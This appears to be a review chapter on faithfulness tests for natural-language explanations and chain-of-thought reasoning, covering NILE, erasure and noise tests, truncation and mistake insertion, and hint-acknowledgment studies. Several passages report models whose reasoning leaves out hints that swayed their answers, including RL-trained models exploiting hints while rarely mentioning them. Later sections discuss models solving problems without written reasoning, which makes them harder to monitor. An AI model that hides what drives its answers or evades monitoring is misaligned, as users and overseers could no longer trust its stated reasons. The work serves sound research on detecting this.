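In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no", with the explanation that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When the question was reversed, it also answered "no", this time with the explanation that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. It answered "no" to the original question in 198 of 200 attempts, and to the reversed question in 126 of 200.

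For the main results, each model answered every question 10 times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it answered less accurately was the one whose right answer went against this bias.

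The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous. That ambiguity cannot explain the rate for GPT-4o-mini, but it could account for much of the rate in the models that scored lowest.

Contradictory answers show that something went wrong in the decision. To show that the reasoning was also unfaithful, Arcuschin and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that the order of the words made a model recall different facts and then reason faithfully from them. In the typical model, the facts changed but the argument did not in 52% of the unfaithful pairs, so different recall could account for many of them. But in 18%, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same, as with the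 river and the salt flat. The researchers could also partly detect the bias toward "yes" or "no" in a model's internal activations before the reasoning began. They call this evidence preliminary, but it points to an influence on the answer that the written reasoning leaves out.

A consistency test that expects an answer to change should check that the change would be warranted. In a later study, Le and colleagues examined existing datasets in which researchers had altered one step of a model's written reasoning. They found that more than half of the alterations were too weak to justify a different answer. For example, calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat matters only if the question depends on it. Standard measures of how much a text's meaning has changed did not detect the weak alterations. Their correlations with human judgments of strength were near zero or negative, while ratings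 by the language model Gemini 3 Flash had correlations of almost 0.9.

The other control is to repeat an identical input, since a model whose answers vary at random will sometimes contradict itself anyway. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave 18 models that process text and images the same evidence in six different orders. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer at least once on about 13% of the questions, averaged over five kinds of reordering. In a subset of tests, two Gemini models changed their answers substantially less often when the same order was repeated six times. The study measured answers, not explanations, but a model that justifies each answer would also have to give conflicting reasons for the same evidence.

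## Changing the explanation to see whether the label changes

In a pipeline, unlike in WT5, one model writes the explanation first, and a second model predicts the label from that explanation alone. Because the label has to depend on the explanation, some researchers have called such systems faithful by construction. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argued that explaining first does not make an explanation faithful. They built a system in which they could replace the explanations and see whether the label changed.

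### Deciding before explaining

In the e-SNLI pipeline, the first network learns to explain the correct label. Kumar and Talukdar point out that it must infer this label before it can explain it. A network that writes "Child does not imply daughter" has in effect already predicted "neutral", because it would have worded an explanation for entailment differently. The second network then only has to recognize the phrasing, such as "X implies Y" for "entailment". On this view, the first network produces the label and the explanation together, and the pipeline resembles a post-hoc system.

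The second half of this argument has good support, since most e-SNLI explanations follow patterns that are tied to one label. The first half is less certain. The generator writes one word at a time, and the label may not be determined before it reaches "does not". Comparing "child" with "daughter" could be what makes "does not" the likely next words, in which case the sentence would describe the decision well. Kumar and Talukdar support their view by citing contradictory explanations that Camburu and colleagues had found in this pipeline. But the labels in the published examples changed along with the explanations, so those cases show that the decision was unstable, not that it came before the explanation. The argument does establish that the order of the outputs is weak evidence about the order of the computation.

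In the e-SNLI pipeline, simply swapping explanations would not show whether the label depends on the explanation. If the sentence about daughters is replaced with a "does not imply" sentence about hockey players, the second network still outputs "neutral". This output is reasonable because the network never receives the premise and hypothesis, so it cannot detect that the new sentence is about something else.

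### One explanation for every label

NILE stands for Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations. It works in three steps:

1. Three generators, each a copy of GPT-2 trained on the e-SNLI explanations for one label, write one candidate explanation each. A generator always argues for its own label, right or wrong.
2. A processor, built on the language model RoBERTa, receives the premise, the hypothesis and the candidates, and computes a score for each label.
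3. The system outputs the label with the highest score, together with the candidate for that label.

One premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball. The entailment generator produced "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction generator produced "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball." The neutral generator's explanation was that touching the propeller does not mean the child is playing with a ball. The first explanation is plainly false. The other two are sensible, and the processor has to select the contradiction generator's explanation over the neutral one to match the gold label, "contradiction".

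The generators no longer need to infer the label, so the decision moves to the processor, where an experimenter can test it. Kumar and Talukdar tried three designs for the processor. In the independent design, one function scores every candidate separately:

$$l_x=s(p,h,t_x)$$

where $p$ is the premise, $h$ the hypothesis and $t_x$ the candidate for label $x$. The aggregate design also uses evidence against a candidate. "A dog is a cat", offered as a reason for entailment, is a good reason to answer "contradiction". The processor therefore computes a score $V_1$ for the evidence in favor of a candidate's claim and a score $V_2$ for the evidence against it, and combines them:

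$$l_{\text{entail}}=\log\left(e^{V_1(t_{\text{entail}})}+e^{V_2(t_{\text{contradict}})}\right)$$

The score for contradiction has the same form, with entailment and contradiction swapped. The score for neutral is $V_1(t_{\text{neutral}})$, because evidence against neutrality does not favor either of the other labels. The append design combines the premise, the hypothesis and all three candidates into one text, which RoBERTa uses to score the labels.

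An independent or aggregate processor cannot ignore the candidate explanations, but it can rely on their form and not their content. Suppose it learns to recognize that "A propeller is a type of ball" has the form of an entailment explanation. It can then use the premise and hypothesis alone to predict whether the pair is an entailment. This gives high accuracy even though the processor ignores what the sentence says about propellers.

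To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added negative examples when training the independent and aggregate versions. For an entailment pair, the processor also received two entailment explanations taken at random from other pairs, and was trained to score the pair's own explanation higher. All three explanations have the same form, so the processor cannot identify the right one by form alone.

NILE scored about the same on the standard measures as an openly post-hoc baseline, which predicts the label from the premise and hypothesis and then outputs the explanation from the generator for that label. The baseline was right on 91.5% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with 90.7% for independent NILE and 86.2% for a version of the e-SNLI pipeline rebuilt with the same language models. On 100 pairs, annotators accepted an average of 81.4 explanations from the baseline and 82.4 from NILE. Because the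 two systems use the same generators, they output the same sentence whenever they choose the same label, so rating that sentence cannot show that the label depended on it in one system and not in the other.

The dependence had a price on unfamiliar text. On MultiNLI, the post-hoc baseline labeled 79.3% of the pairs correctly and independent NILE 72.9%.

### Erasing explanations and shuffling them

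Kumar and Talukdar first tested the processor by erasure, following measures DeYoung and colleagues had proposed for extractive rationales. They removed either the candidate explanations or the premise and hypothesis from its input. Then they replaced each pair's explanations with randomly chosen ones of the same form from other pairs. For the propeller pair, the candidates might now be "Sisters are women", "competing and catching are different actions" and "Not all rides at amusement parks are a movie." The table shows label accuracy on the SNLI development set.

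| Version | Complete input | Pair only | Explanations only | Explanations shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative examples, independent | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| No negative examples, aggregate | 91.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| No negative examples, append | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Full NILE, independent | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| Full NILE, aggregate | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

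When every explanation was about the wrong pair, the independent version without negative examples lost only 3.5 points. It needed a sentence of each form, but almost any such sentence worked. Full NILE fell to about chance, so its labels did depend on whether the explanations fit the pair.

The erasure test had given the opposite result. Under that test, an explanation is more likely to be faithful if accuracy falls when the explanation is removed and holds up when only the explanation is left. The independent and aggregate versions all look perfect when the explanations are removed, but their design guarantees this. Without the candidate explanations, the independent processor computes the same function of the same input three times, so the three scores are equal and accuracy has to fall to a third. When only the explanations are left, the versions without negative examples look much better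 than full NILE, with about 70% to 75% accuracy compared with 41% to 46%.

But the second count measures what a processor can do with only the explanations, which may differ from what it does when it also has the pair. "A propeller is a type of ball" is false whatever the premise, so a processor could often reject a bad candidate without the pair. The shuffling results show that the same processor relies mostly on the pair when it is available. Full NILE has learned to check candidates against the pair, so it has little basis for choosing a label when the pair is missing. A processor that makes this comparison can be expected to score low on explanations alone, although the test counts a low score as a failure.

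The append version shows that text can come before the answer and hardly affect it. Erasing all three explanations lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Irrelevant explanations lowered it by about three points, so the text had some effect.

The training limits how much the shuffling result proves. Full NILE's negative training examples are random explanations of the same form as those in the probe, so it was trained for this test. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge this, and also that closing one loophole may lead the system to use others. A random explanation is usually about different people and objects, so a processor could check that an explanation has the right form and mentions a child and a ball, and still take the answer from the pair. A harder probe would keep the form and topic but give a bad reason, such as "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while standing on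 grass." Kumar and Talukdar left the search for further biases to future work, and argued that NILE's advantage is that it makes such a search possible.

Even a processor that passed the harder probe would leave part of the decision unexplained. To reject "A propeller is a type of ball", it has to use knowledge about propellers that isn't in any of the three sentences. The output would show which reason the system accepted, but not why it accepted that reason over the others.

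### What the second model needs

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith tested whether free-text explanations carry enough information for pipelines to work. They built all their models from T5-Base, a small version of T5. They trained one model to predict the label from human explanations alone, then gave it explanations from humans, from a joint model, and from a generator trained to explain without being given labels. They trained another model to predict the label from both the input and the human explanation.

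| Dataset | Human explanation | Joint model's explanation | Pipeline's explanation | Human explanation and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 90.52% | 89.11% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.84% | 62.00% | 53.47% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.63% | 53.15% | 45.45% | 80.84% |

The joint model's explanations indicated the gold label better on all three datasets, by 8.5 points on CoS-E 1.0. Wiegreffe and colleagues agreed with Kumar and Talukdar that a generator has to infer the label to explain it, and suspected that a generator trained without labels would do this badly. They added that an explanation should depend on the question as well as the text. Some datasets contain annotations of the same sentences for several tasks, such as identifying the meaning of each word and finding which expressions refer to the same person. A generator that receives only the sentence would have to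 give the same explanation for every task.

The gap was only 1.4 points on e-SNLI. That dataset has three labels and about 549,000 training examples, whereas CoS-E 1.0 has 7,610 examples and thousands of different answers. A generator can learn from e-SNLI what each label's explanations look like, even without seeing the labels.

These results are evidence about the explanations' quality, not their faithfulness. The joint model outputs its answer before its explanation, and the easiest way to write an explanation that indicates the answer is to repeat it. A generator that only justified whatever label it was given would show the same advantage. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a large joint model could learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations equally well without sharing any information between the two, so they then tested joint models with noise and with attributions.

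Human explanations are also often incomplete without the question, because people write them for readers who know it. Adding the input to the explanation raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E 1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E 1.11 (last column of the table). In the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the explanation is that this "indicates a good time". A second model that receives only this sentence has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without knowing the question. The e-SNLI annotators were told to write self-contained sentences, which probably accounts for the small gain there. In CoS-E 1.11, some of the gain must come from the useless entries, since nobody can choose an answer from "Rivers flow trough valleys".

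The second model lacks information it needs if it receives only the explanation, but if it also receives the input, it may answer from that and ignore the explanation, as NILE's append version nearly did.

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a model that receives the input and an explanation with one that receives only the input. On CoS-E 1.0, human explanations raised accuracy by 21.26 points, while the pipeline's explanations lowered it by 12.11 points and the joint model's by 6.21. The model had been trained on human explanations, which are usually reliable guides to the answer, and it evidently still followed the generated ones even when they made its predictions less accurate. Whether a second model uses an explanation therefore depends a great deal on how useful explanations were during its training.

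Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, trained a generator without human explanations. It received a CommonsenseQA question and learned to output words that helped a classifier choose the right answer. When the classifier was a large language model with no other constraint, the generated words were meaningless to people, and the classifier answered 70.0% of the questions correctly both with the words and after the researchers blanked them out.

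They then trained the generator to serve a second, simple classifier at the same time. This classifier never received the question and only measured how similar the generated words were to each answer choice, so the generator had to produce relevant words. The large classifier now relied on the words too. In the best version, its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 60.7% when the words were blank.

This version outputs a list of words, such as "band concert orchestra music show" for a question about what would use a musical instrument. Such lists can expose gaps in a model's knowledge. For a question about what a good hostess does with a smile, the generator wrote "dinner eat serve food meals", apparently confusing a hostess with a waitress, although the classifier correctly chose "welcome guests". But the words are closer to a first guess at the answer than to a reason for it. As in the argument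 about the e-SNLI pipeline, the generator has done most of the reasoning toward an answer before it outputs anything.

### Cutting short and corrupting a chain of thought

The same design reappeared in large language models as chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. One model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and it still has access to the question when it answers, so nothing in the design forces it to use the reasoning.

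In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. In the first test, they cut each chain off at every point from before the first sentence to after the last, and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer wherever the text ends, the rest of the reasoning was probably post-hoc.

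In the second test, the researchers had another model add a mistake to one sentence of the original model's reasoning, then let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population that owns at least four. It originally multiplied the two numbers and correctly answered 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

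Each test's score is zero if the answer never changes and increases the more often it changes. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
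| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, the algebra dataset that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its reasoning when it could not solve the problems without it. AQuA fits this well, since the model's 28% accuracy without reasoning is not far above the 20% expected from guessing. LogiQA fits less well, because the reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point. A model can therefore follow its written reasoning without benefiting from it. Further experiments supported the general idea, as smaller models often relied on their reasoning more than larger ones did, and models relied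 on it less for easier addition problems.

An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the text, because a model might reach the same answer to a science question directly or by reasoning. Adding mistakes to the reasoning helps distinguish these cases, because the text then leads toward a different answer. On all eight tasks, adding mistakes changed more answers than cutting the reasoning short, which suggests that the model sometimes followed its text on questions it could have answered without it. Chance may account for part of the difference, because the model wrote the rest of the reasoning again after each mistake.

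Changed answers also need careful interpretation, because a chain of thought often ends by naming an option, which the model may simply copy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) repeated both kinds of test on newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. Removing the last part of the reasoning had less effect than inserting a plausible but wrong final value, which the models often copied. According to the paper, the small effect of removal may mean that models continue the reasoning internally. The earlier part of the text may also have contained everything needed to finish.

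Kumar and Talukdar had raised a worry about form for NLI, and a similar one applies here. A model's word choice or punctuation could encode information that helps it answer but means nothing to a human reader. Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact phrasing was not what helped. This test would not have detected the problem in e-SNLI, where a paraphrase of "does not imply" gives away the label just as well. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether more computation alone would help. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on some.

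Lanham and colleagues point out that even reasoning the answer depends on may leave out something important, but it has fewer ways to be unfaithful than post-hoc reasoning.

### Hard problems solved without written reasoning

The model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 needed written reasoning for algebra problems from exam practice books. Current models need it for far fewer tasks. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. According to an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes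 for the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way.

The change does not seem to be limited to one model. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of the tasks models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, traced part of the improvement to pretraining. Models that predict ordinary text better (have lower perplexity) also reason better without writing anything down, and some architecture changes improve this unwritten reasoning too. Better base models should therefore need written reasoning for fewer problems.

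A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still rely on the reasoning when it does write it. Changing the written reasoning is the only way to show whether it does, and the result applies only to the model and task tested. The most reassuring result of 2023 came from AQuA, a set of algebra problems on which the model did little better than guessing when it wrote no reasoning. A comparable task for a model like GPT-6 Astra would have to be much harder.

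## Changing the input to see whether label and explanation move together

In a joint model such as WT5, editing the explanation cannot change the label, because the model generates the label first. But if the model uses the same information from the input to produce both, a change to the input should affect both. Wiegreffe and colleagues called this connection label-rationale association and tested it in two ways on their joint T5 models for e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

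### Adding noise

T5 first converts each word of the input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the first test, robustness equivalence, Wiegreffe and colleagues added normally distributed noise, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to every embedding. Their examples show the output as the variance rises from 0 to 35. A model passes if its labels and explanations break down at about the same level of noise. If a level of noise ruined one but not the other, they would conclude that the two could not be strongly associated.

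They counted how many labels changed and how many were still correct. They again measured explanation quality by how much another model's accuracy changed when it received the explanation as well as the question.

For the CoS-E question about eating a hamburger with friends, the joint model's output changed as follows:

| Variance | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | have fun | "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" |
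| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | the first sentence again, with the hamburger and friends added |
| 20 | a fragment of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 30 | none | "a indigestion", repeated |
| 35 | none | the letter "a" and a row of punctuation marks |

The averages for CoS-E 1.0 followed the same pattern. Label accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew similar conclusions for the other two datasets and reported a high association between labels and explanations.

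The result is weaker than it looks because the two measurements are not independent. The explanation-quality score depends on the gold label, so a clear explanation of a wrong answer lowers it. When noise makes the answers wrong, the score will therefore tend to fall even if each explanation still fits its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate poor explanations from poor label predictions.

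The label measure has a related problem, because under heavy noise it tests whether the model can still produce text in the right format. T5 writes the answer, a separator and the explanation as one string. Under heavy noise it often left out the separator, and the researchers then counted the answer as wrong. Accuracy on CoS-E 1.0 therefore fell to zero rather than to the one third expected from guessing.

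At a variance of 20, the model usually stopped writing sensible English rather than switching to another answer and giving a new reason for it. The same decoder writes both the label and the explanation, so both would fail at this point whether or not they depended on the same reasons.

The label does switch in one published example, where T5 was asked where a man who wants air conditioning during Saturday's game would install it. It answered "house" up to a noise variance of 15, but at 20 it answered "movie theatre" and explained that this "is the only option that is not a movie". The explanation changed with the label, but it is a poor reason for it. T5 wrote the label before the explanation, so a model that merely justified the label it had just written would have behaved the same way.

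Stability can be misleading too. Another question was what a computer might cause for someone who uses it to talk to their granddaughter. The right answer is "happiness", but the model answered "stress" and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". With noise up to a variance of 15, the label stayed the same and the wording of the explanation changed only slightly. The two therefore count as associated, although the explanation gives no reason for "stress".

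### Removing the words that matter

The second test, feature importance agreement, is about which input words each output depends on. For the word at position $i$, with embedding $x_i$, Wiegreffe and colleagues computed one importance score for the label and one for the explanation:

$$a_{\text{label}}(x_i)=\sum_{k\in\mathcal L}\left\|\nabla_{x_i}\,\ell_k\right\|_1 \qquad a_{\text{expl}}(x_i)=\sum_{k\in\mathcal R}\left\|\nabla_{x_i}\,\ell_k\right\|_1$$

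Here $\ell_k$ is the model's score for the $k$-th word of its output, $\mathcal L$ contains the positions of the label, and $\mathcal R$ contains those of the explanation. The gradient measures how sensitive that score is to small changes in the embedding, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the hamburger question, "friends" has a high label importance if a small change to its embedding would greatly change the score for "have fun".

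The test then has four steps:

1. Rank the input words by their importance for one output, such as the label.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in every example.
3. Train a new joint model on the masked examples. Without retraining, the model might do worse only because it had never seen masked inputs of this kind.
4. Measure the damage to the other output, here the explanation, and compare it with the damage from masking random words.

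Wiegreffe and colleagues found on all three datasets that masking the words that mattered for the label reduced explanation quality more than masking random words did, and that masking the words that mattered for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than random masking did. Label accuracy fell further when they masked the words that mattered for the label. They had also checked that the gradients identified useful words by confirming that masking the top words for an output damaged that output.

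This is better evidence than the noise test because it concerns particular words rather than a general breakdown. But random masking is a low standard, since many random words are articles and prepositions, while almost any task involving a sentence depends on its main nouns and verbs. Translating the hamburger question into French and identifying its topic would probably both require "hamburger" and "friends".

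The imaginary classifier that reacts to "sleeping" would probably pass as well, because its label and the generated explanation both depend on that word. The explanation, that nobody can play a guitar and sleep at the same time, also depends on the conflict between the two activities, which has no effect on the label.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) later compared such tests in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* and called it surprising that the T5 models had passed. They suspected that the similarity thresholds were too loose and criticized some design choices as poorly motivated. Wiegreffe and colleagues had described both tests as a sanity check for properties that are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Passing rules out only the worst case, in which the label and the explanation come from unrelated processes, though a failure would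 have been strong evidence against the joint models.

### Inserting a word that changes the label

In a sharper test, the experimenter makes one small change to the input and so knows what the explanation should mention. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) inserted words that changed a model's label, then checked whether the new explanation contained any of those words.

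In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicted "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit in the premise is black. The explanation also changed, to "A man is not a tall person." This supports the new label but doesn't mention the suit's color, which made the difference.

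To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues trained a T5 model to fill gaps in a sentence so that the sentence fits a chosen label. For each example, they tried four positions with four candidates each. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines the results of both methods and gives the range over four model designs.

| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the label | Share of these where the explanation left it out | Share of all examples |
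|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

(ComVE is a dataset in which a model picks the sentence that violates common sense.)

The figures in the last column, like the earlier counts of contradictory explanations, depend on how hard the researchers searched. Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more positions and candidates would probably uncover more failures, and they warn against treating these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The middle column is more informative. On CoS-E, when the search had changed the label, it usually found an explanation that omitted the cause of the change.

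The four designs included joint and separate models, and in some of them the explanation depended on a given label. One design resembled NILE. None was consistently more faithful than the others, so these results do not support the idea that explaining before predicting the label makes an explanation more faithful.

An explanation that omits the inserted word may still be faithful. The word might have shifted the model's attention to another part of the input, which then decided the label. Atanasova and colleagues consider this rare and argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway, because inserting it changed the prediction. An explanation could also have used a synonym, but they checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases.

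Passing the test proves even less, because the explanation only has to contain the inserted word. A model that copied the "Just because" template from e-SNLI, which repeats the whole premise and hypothesis, would mention every inserted word without explaining the label.

Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the explanations themselves. If the reasons in an explanation are sufficient, the model should predict the same label when it receives them as input. One model labeled a pair neutral, with the explanation "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When this explanation was turned into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the model predicted entailment. On e-SNLI, they could build such inputs for 39% to 45% of the examples, and roughly a fifth of these received a different label. But the new inputs leave out the rest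 of the original scene, so a model may reasonably label them differently.

### Hints in the prompt

Researchers soon applied the same idea to large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added a cue that favored one answer and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. In one version of the best-known early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), the prompt contained worked examples in which the right answer was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

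In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to newer models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so long reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. They also found that models trained with reinforcement learning learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

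*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of hints and 498 questions. Across 41,832 runs, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that invited them to agree with a user 53.9% of the time.

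Young also tested DeepSeek-R1, but even Young's lowest rate is slightly higher than the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported for that model. So the rate also depends on how researchers run the test and what they count as an acknowledgment. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three automated methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints from a user, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. A model might write "the user thinks the answer is C" and then argue for C on other grounds. One method may count this as an acknowledgment, while another may require the model to state that the suggestion influenced it.

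The results also depend on which text the researchers examine. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 such models. Only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of them, and neither text did in 11.8%, so someone who read only the final answer would have missed the hint about two thirds of the time. The final answer is the text most like the rationales of 2016 to 2021, since the model writes it for a reader after doing most of the reasoning.

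Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful as far as it goes. They call such an explanation incomplete. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the relevant cases. They then gave three arguments that this figure overstates the problem:

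- **Other tests disagree.** They replaced the reasoning with three dots, or trained the model to forget the content of one step, and checked whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed one of these.
- **More samples reveal more hints.** They generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it was close to 90% for the model Gemma 3 4B. It stayed below 50% for the other two models.
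- **The hint can act through the reasoning.** Even when the text did not mention the hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through what the model wrote. The reasoning was therefore not always an afterthought.

The second argument is the weakest, because a user normally reads one explanation, not 16. If each sample had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1-0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. A model that usually leaves the hint out can therefore still produce a high figure. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or was a set of black squares beside an option.

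The third argument concerns written reasons that do contribute to the answer. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to list only the evidence for C, and this evidence then leads it to choose C. A reader would wrongly expect the same answer without the professor's opinion. Whether one calls the explanation unfaithful or incomplete, it leaves out the opinion's influence, which the reader most needs to know about. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

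Omissions also occur without planted answers. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes edits to decision scenarios given to GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models mentioned some kinds of edits far more often than others, and their stated reasons omitted some edits that substantially changed their decisions. Changed numbers are easier to name than changes in the prose, so these results do not show that models cannot detect particular influences. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both report some results, but their different methods make their models hard to compare.

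### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests measure what Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with each other, under one input or several. As with the search for contradictions, passing these tests does not show that the answer and the explanation came from the same process.

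Barez and colleagues discuss a case in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route inside the network resembled a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60, while others did the calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. If the model adds correctly, its answers will match the school method for any pair of numbers, so changing the numbers would not reveal that the description is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues discovered the error only by examining the network's internal features.

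If the tests all measured the same property, their results should agree. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 language models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. For four of these tests, the table shows the share of e-SNLI explanations that passed.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | Mistral 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word appears in the explanation | 65% | 60% | 58% |
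| Biasing cue does not sway the model unmentioned | 1% | 47% | 100% |
| Answer changes after a mistake in the reasoning | 58% | 26% | 0% |
| Answer survives a paraphrase of the reasoning | 47% | 59% | 100% |

GPT-2 hardly reacts to changes in the text, so it passes when the answer should stay the same and fails when the answer should change. Its scores of 0% and 100% therefore reveal little about its explanations. LLaMA 2 7B did no better than guessing on this task, so there was little reasoning for its explanations to describe. Some disagreement between the tests is also natural, because the first concerns explanations written after the answer and the other three concern reasoning written before it. But those three tests also disagree with each other, with results for LLaMA 2 7B ranging from 1% to 58%.

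Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure called CC-SHAP that requires no edited inputs. It is a finer version of feature importance agreement. For each input word $j$, they estimate its Shapley value $\phi_j$, the average change in the model's output when that word is added to different subsets of the other words. They turn these values into shares:

$$r_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

They do this for the answer and for every word of the explanation, and average the shares over each text. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of shares, $C(P)$ for the prediction and $C(E)$ for the explanation:

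$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\cos\left(C(P),\,C(E)\right)$$

A score of 1 means that the input words contribute in the same proportions to the label and the explanation. Wu and Mooney had used a similar score for objects in photographs. On e-SNLI, explanations written after the answer scored between −0.11 and 0.18, so the two sets of contributions had little in common in any of the models.

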